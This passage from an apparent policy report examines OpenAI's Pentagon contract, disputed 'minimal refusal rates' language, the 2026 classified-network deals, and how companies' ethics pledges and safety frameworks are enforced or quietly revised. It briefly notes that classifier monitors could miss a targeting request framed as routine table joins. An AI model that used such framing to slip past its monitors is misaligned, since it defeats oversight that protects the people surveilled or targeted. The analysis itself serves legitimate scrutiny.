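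One of these controls is that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself (edge deployment), which the contract does not cover. This argument is good for a drone that must keep working after the enemy jams its radio, but weaker for other weapons. An unnamed source told The Verge, as Glover reports, that large models in the cloud do much of the identifying and tracking of targets. A model on a server could choose a target and send its position to a missile. Cloud deployment does nothing to prevent surveillance, which already needs large data centres, and OpenAI did not rely on it when answering the question about surveillance.

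OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers, smaller models that monitor the main model and can block it. The company says the classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. A classifier could probably catch a request to rank people for an air strike. The profiling example is harder to catch, because an instruction to join two tables by device number looks like routine data work, and the tables may not reveal who the people are or where the data came from.

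OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also work with the government. The Intercept questions how they could oversee a department with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Altman reportedly told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the contract. The engineers may notice misuse and report it to OpenAI, which could end the contract. Secrecy rules would normally stop the engineers from telling the public.

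Finally, OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only weakly. It gives the date of Directive 3000.09, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" with no date. The text cites the surveillance statutes by the years Congress passed them, and Congress has amended them since. The unpublished part of the contract may freeze all these rules.

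President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). If the revised directive requires less human involvement, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree over which version governs the contract.

The memorandum may also conflict with OpenAI's control over its safety systems. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks a request prevents at least one use, and OpenAI says it will keep updating its classifiers. OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon approved this when it signed the contract. But the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National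 Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the clause settles who controls a deployed system "on the government's terms".

Anthropic's Amodei, who had a commercial motive to criticise the contract, dismissed it as "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, had no such motive. She resigned on 7 March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

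### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's argument depends heavily on its models' ability to refuse requests. Later in 2026, The Intercept published a document, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, suggesting that the Pentagon wanted the models to refuse as little as possible. The Intercept has separately been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024.

The document, labelled P00003, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate page, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version numbered P00003.

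The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether this document was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

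OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That denial is narrower than Evans's because it does not cover any version that was later replaced.

Both denials may be true. Agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and a draft could carry the same number as the final version. But neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the correct document, which would have been the simplest way to support their denials. The 27 February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading about mission models, and the government redacted all of its text.

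It is also unclear what the phrase would have meant in practice. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant something milder. Ordinary chatbots refuse some harmless military questions, and a supplier could train a model to answer those while separate classifiers still blocked the worst requests. Either way, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted some influence over refusals, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's claim that the Pentagon had left OpenAI free to decide what to refuse.

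### The agreements of May 2026

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Early reports listed fewer companies because the Pentagon added Oracle hours after the first announcement (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

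The agreements cover networks at two levels. The lower level, Impact Level 6, holds information classified up to secret, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The Pentagon wants the technology to combine data and "augment warfighter decision-making". It published no restrictions on surveillance or weapons beyond the word "lawful".

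These agreements extended the policy Hegseth set in January to most of Anthropic's main American competitors. If a company now refuses to permit "any lawful use", the Pentagon can probably turn to several other suppliers. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

Several of the eight companies also sell other companies' models through their clouds. The Pentagon could already get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure while OpenAI banned military use. If one of these companies resells a model on a classified network, its terms may apply instead of the developer's.

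The Pentagon has not said whether the eight contracts are alike. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven companies accepted OpenAI's terms. That seems doubtful for Google. It reportedly must adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it has full discretion over its own.

In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts and the reasons for any differences between them. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse commercial data, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She wrote that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they permitted lawful operational use.

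## Why companies write narrow pledges, and what can enforce them

A company may write a narrow pledge to calm critics without giving up much, or to head off a law. It may publish a rule that its staff seldom apply, or deliberately promise no more than it can keep. Companies with different motives are likely to behave differently once public attention moves on. Whatever the motive, whether a pledge can be enforced depends on who has power over the company and how much they can find out.

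### Four explanations and their predictions

A company that mainly wants to calm its critics is likely to make its pledge when public anger is greatest, and to give up business it will hardly miss. IBM's withdrawal from face recognition fits this prediction, because the business had earned it little. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does not, since the government's response threatened billions of dollars of its revenue. A pledge that sacrifices little revenue is weak evidence of a company's intentions, because a company with no objection to the work could easily make the same one.

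If a company makes a pledge to forestall or shape a law, it will probably do so while legislators are considering one, and lobby for mild rules at the same time. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes, found that American trade associations imposed them on members only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. Microsoft was promoting state face recognition laws when it announced that it would not sell the technology to police. But a company that sincerely wants regulation would lobby for it too, so the content of the bills it supports is better evidence of its motives than the lobbying itself.

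The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation that does not assume deliberate deception. They argued that organisations adopt formal rules because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy whether or not the rules improve the work. Strict compliance often gets in the way of the work, so organisations let their practice diverge from their rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organisations also avoid close inspection and rely on "confidence and good faith". Applied to AI, this theory predicts that a company will publish rules but do little to monitor compliance. A policy team may sincerely write a rule that the sales team never consults. Google's work for Israel partly fits, because Google expected to see little of what the customer did. But Google's ethics reviewers also stopped a bid for a drone project, so its principles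 had some effect on daily work.

Finally, a company may write narrowly because it wants to keep its word. If it cannot see how customers use a product, it has good reason not to make promises about that use. A company with this motive should choose precise terms, answer questions about borderline customers and announce its changes. IBM fell short of this by leaving "general purpose" undefined. Microsoft's current code is better because it specifies which police forces it covers.

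The same pledge can have more than one explanation. An engineer may want a rule the company can keep, a lobbyist may see its political use, and the press office may choose when to announce it.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical promises that improve a company's image or ward off regulation without changing what the company does. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI. He had helped draft "red lines" for the guidelines, including one on lethal autonomous weapons, but the expert group dropped the term "red lines". Evan Greer made a similar accusation about Amazon's moratorium.

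The charge can explain why companies leave the most important words undefined, but it is hard to disprove, because a critic can say that a pledge the company kept demanded little and that one it abandoned was a fraud. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 of the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics treat all ethical work in the industry as a front. Even an insincere pledge can be useful to other people. Google employees cited the company's 2018 principles when they questioned a later Pentagon contract, and Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance gave it grounds to cut off an Israeli military unit.

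### The face recognition law that has not come

Amazon hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules, and Microsoft promised to wait for a national law, but Congress has not passed one. On 25 June 2020, two weeks after the announcements, several members introduced a moratorium on federal use of the technology, according to *Jayapal Joins Colleagues In Introducing Bicameral Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2020), from Pramila Jayapal's office. They were still reintroducing it in September 2026. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), from the same office, describes a narrower bill that would cover only the two main immigration enforcement agencies.

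In late 2024 the Congressional Research Service wrote that no federal laws specifically governed law enforcement's use of face recognition (quoted in Biometric Update's *US election rolls over unresolved biometrics oversight debates*). The US still has no single comprehensive statute on the technology, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* counts fifteen states that limit or ban some police uses.

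The moratorium bill would be far easier to enforce than any company's pledge. According to IANS, only another act of Congress could lift the ban, courts could not admit information that agencies had collected in violation of it, and people could sue if an agency used their biometric data unlawfully. But passing the bill might not meet Microsoft's condition. The bill would bind federal agencies, which Microsoft's current police ban leaves out, and would reach city police only through conditions on federal grants.

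Legislators also have trouble with the definitions that let companies work around their pledges. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) compares two pending bills. One would define face recognition to include software that infers a person's emotions or location from their face, head or body, while the other covers only systems that identify people and verify who they are. A law with the narrower definition would leave out facial analysis, much as Amazon's service terms do.

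The lack of a law is only weak evidence that companies made the pledges to prevent one. They may have relieved some of the pressure on Congress in 2020, but the disagreement over definitions could have delayed a law even without the pledges.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies tried voluntary promises about thirty years before the AI companies did. Their trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after public trust in the industry had collapsed, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution, so each firm chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association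 could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996.

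Some chemicals are far more toxic than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the inverse of the quantity at which a spill must be reported. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated the weighted emissions expected from a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry, and subtracted this from the facility's actual weighted emissions. A positive result meant that the facility was dirtier than its peers. They scored each firm by averaging the results for its facilities, giving larger facilities more weight.

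Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. In some of their models members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study does not show that the programme did harm. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress that the programme had not caused.

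King and Lenox acknowledged that their models explained little of the variation between firms, and that members might have looked dirtier because they reported more accurately. They thought the programme could act as a "smoke screen", since outsiders could no longer tell careful members from careless ones. They contrasted it with a scheme in the American nuclear industry, where the industry body had twice passed its findings to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggested that voluntary codes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

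The chemical association later made the programme stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

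A restraint pledge, such as a promise not to sell to police, is easier to judge than Responsible Care's promise to manage waste well, because a sale either happened or did not. But the researchers who studied the chemical industry had official figures for every large factory, and no agency publishes comparable figures on the face searches that police run through a cloud service or the questions that soldiers put to a language model.

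### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Most required companies to do something, such as test models for dangers or label AI-generated images. Their scope was narrow. The July 2023 text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that never released a model better than its rivals' would have had no obligations under it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. The companies also intended to follow the commitments only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

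*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. Two researchers independently judged each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Anthropic was second at 80 percent, and Apple scored 13 percent.

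Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, according to the paper. It gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, apparently because it lists Palantir among the zeros but gives it full marks in the score table. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which also helps market them.

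These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that kept a commitment and published nothing about it got no credit. The scoring could also be generous. Many companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

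The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, partly because the commitments were vague. If trained readers with the same evidence cannot agree on whether a company has kept its promise, the public is unlikely to be able to tell. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, aimed at particular kinds of company, with evidence that outsiders could check. Their finding supports the case companies make for narrow pledges, but only if the wording is also clear and the company publishes what it does.

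### How companies describe their own revisions

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how honestly AI developers report changes to the promises in their safety frameworks. These documents explain how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. They are separate from usage policies, but the same companies write both and can revise both.

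Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions and compared each significant change with the company's account of the revision. Of the 392 changes in revisions that came with an account, 64 percent were "silent" under a strict test, meaning the account did not tell readers that the particular commitment had changed in that direction. Under a lenient test, which counted any mention of the general type of commitment as disclosure, 30 percent were silent. For instance, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it removed the example of a doubling from a threshold for AI that speeds up research.

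Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Under the strict test, companies did not mention 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu considers this evidence of decoupling. If busy staff were overlooking details, they should miss both kinds of change about equally often. The pattern does not prove that companies meant to hide anything, because the people who write the announcements may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

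Zhu worked alone, so no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. The models often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, so the gap between the strict and lenient figures is less certain than the general direction of the results.

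Companies have treated other policies similarly. In May 2025 the French developer Mistral deleted a sentence about its efforts to remove identifying details from data before training on it, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic chatbot services, found that most offered no earlier versions of their policies. The terms of Grok, xAI's chatbot, allow the company to notify most users of a change by updating the date at the top of the page.

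### Means of enforcement

Most ways of enforcing a pledge work best when a company has broken it and someone has evidence of the breach. They differ more in how they handle a company that acts within the pledge's wording, uses its exceptions or rewrites it.

| Means | Conduct within the wording | Exception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | Only if the company misled people about the scope | Only if the company misled people about exceptions | Quiet, retroactive changes |
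| Contract terms | No | No, if the contract allows it | Only if a change needs both sides' consent |
| Investors | By vote or pressure | By vote or pressure | By vote or pressure |
| Staff | By protest or resignation | By protest, if they learn of it | By protest or resignation |
| Public archives | Help to document the scope | Only published ones | Expose it |
| Technical limits | Can block it | The company can lift the limit | The limit lasts until the company changes it |

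### Deception law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it, though many states have similar laws. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

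The FTC has held companies to published privacy promises. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC had accused the company of changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data, without telling them or getting their consent. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. It alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, when it was on by default for many of them. Everalbum had to delete the algorithms it had developed with the data. Because both cases were settled, no court ruled on the promises.

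In February 2024 the FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* extended the argument to AI. It warned that a company might break the law if it began using customers' data for AI training and told them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning "late in coming". Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) summarised the principle as a rule that a business cannot unilaterally renege on the privacy commitments under which it collected data.

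That principle does not fit restraint pledges well. Gateway's customers had handed over their data under the old promise, so the company could not fairly change the terms afterwards, but people who admired Google's 2018 list had usually given Google nothing in return for it. If a company openly dropped a pledge and applied the change only to future contracts, the FTC would struggle to call that deception.

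Legal enforcement is more promising where a company's announcement was broader than its binding terms. Regulators consider the overall impression a company creates, and a clause deep in its service terms may not correct a misleading headline. The FTC could argue that Amazon's announcement about "police use" misled people, because its terms covered only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, but it would have to show that this mattered to consumers' decisions. By the same reasoning, the FTC would have a stronger argument about exceptions against Meta, whose Llama policy does not mention them, than against Anthropic, whose usage policy does.

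### Contracts and investors

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, not the public, even if the contract includes a published usage policy. The parties must also show that the other side broke a term. A negotiated contract is harder to rewrite than a usage policy. Anthropic's two limits were in the military's terms and stayed there despite the Pentagon's demands, although the government then tried to stop buying from the company altogether.

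Shareholders can put a proposal to a vote without showing that anyone broke a promise, so they can challenge conduct that a pledge's wording permits. In December 2025, however, Microsoft's shareholders voted down a proposal asking for an assessment of the company's human rights checks. Suing for securities fraud in the United States is much harder, because the investor must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to investors, and that the investor relied on it and lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss general statements about values as "puffery", meaning talk too vague to rely on. A precise pledge gives investors more to sue over, so a cautious lawyer has reason to prefer either a vague pledge or a very narrow one.

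### Staff

Employees need no legal claim to protest, and they can object to work that a pledge allows. Their power depends on how much the company needs them and whether they know about a contract. Google gave way to employees over Project Maven in 2018, but its staff did not stop the classified agreement of 2026, which many of them learned about late or not at all. An employee who reveals such a contract also takes a risk, because whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and breaking a public promise can be legal.

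### Public archives

Anyone can save a policy page and compare it with the next version. Computer Weekly used archived copies to find out when Amazon narrowed its moratorium. The Midas Project, a non-profit, logs unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. These records can show that a company changed its text, but not what it sold or to whom.

Archivists can also miss versions. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed a safety framework's text but kept the same address or version label, and in two of them the changes were significant. Anthropic keeps a list of changes to its separate compliance framework but has withdrawn three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

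Two jurisdictions now require some of this record-keeping. California requires large developers to publish a significantly changed safety framework, with a justification, within thirty days, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice must provide a changelog. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list every significant change and its direction, because a developer can justify a revision without identifying what changed. The current requirements apply to frameworks for catastrophic risks, so a company could quietly rewrite a pledge about police customers without violating them.

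### Technical limits

A company that runs a model or service on its own servers can refuse a request without going to court or proving anything. It can also block more than its pledge forbids. Amazon controls access to face matching separately from object detection, so it could withhold face matching from every account it knows belongs to a law enforcement agency, including federal agencies. That would settle in practice the question its terms leave open, though it would not stop a contractor that ran searches for the police without telling Amazon.

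The company can also remove such a limit without telling anyone, so outsiders would need regular independent tests to know whether it was still in place. Once a customer has its own copy of a model, as with Llama, the developer can no longer block anything on that copy. Government customers may also demand control over the limits. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the Pentagon's request.
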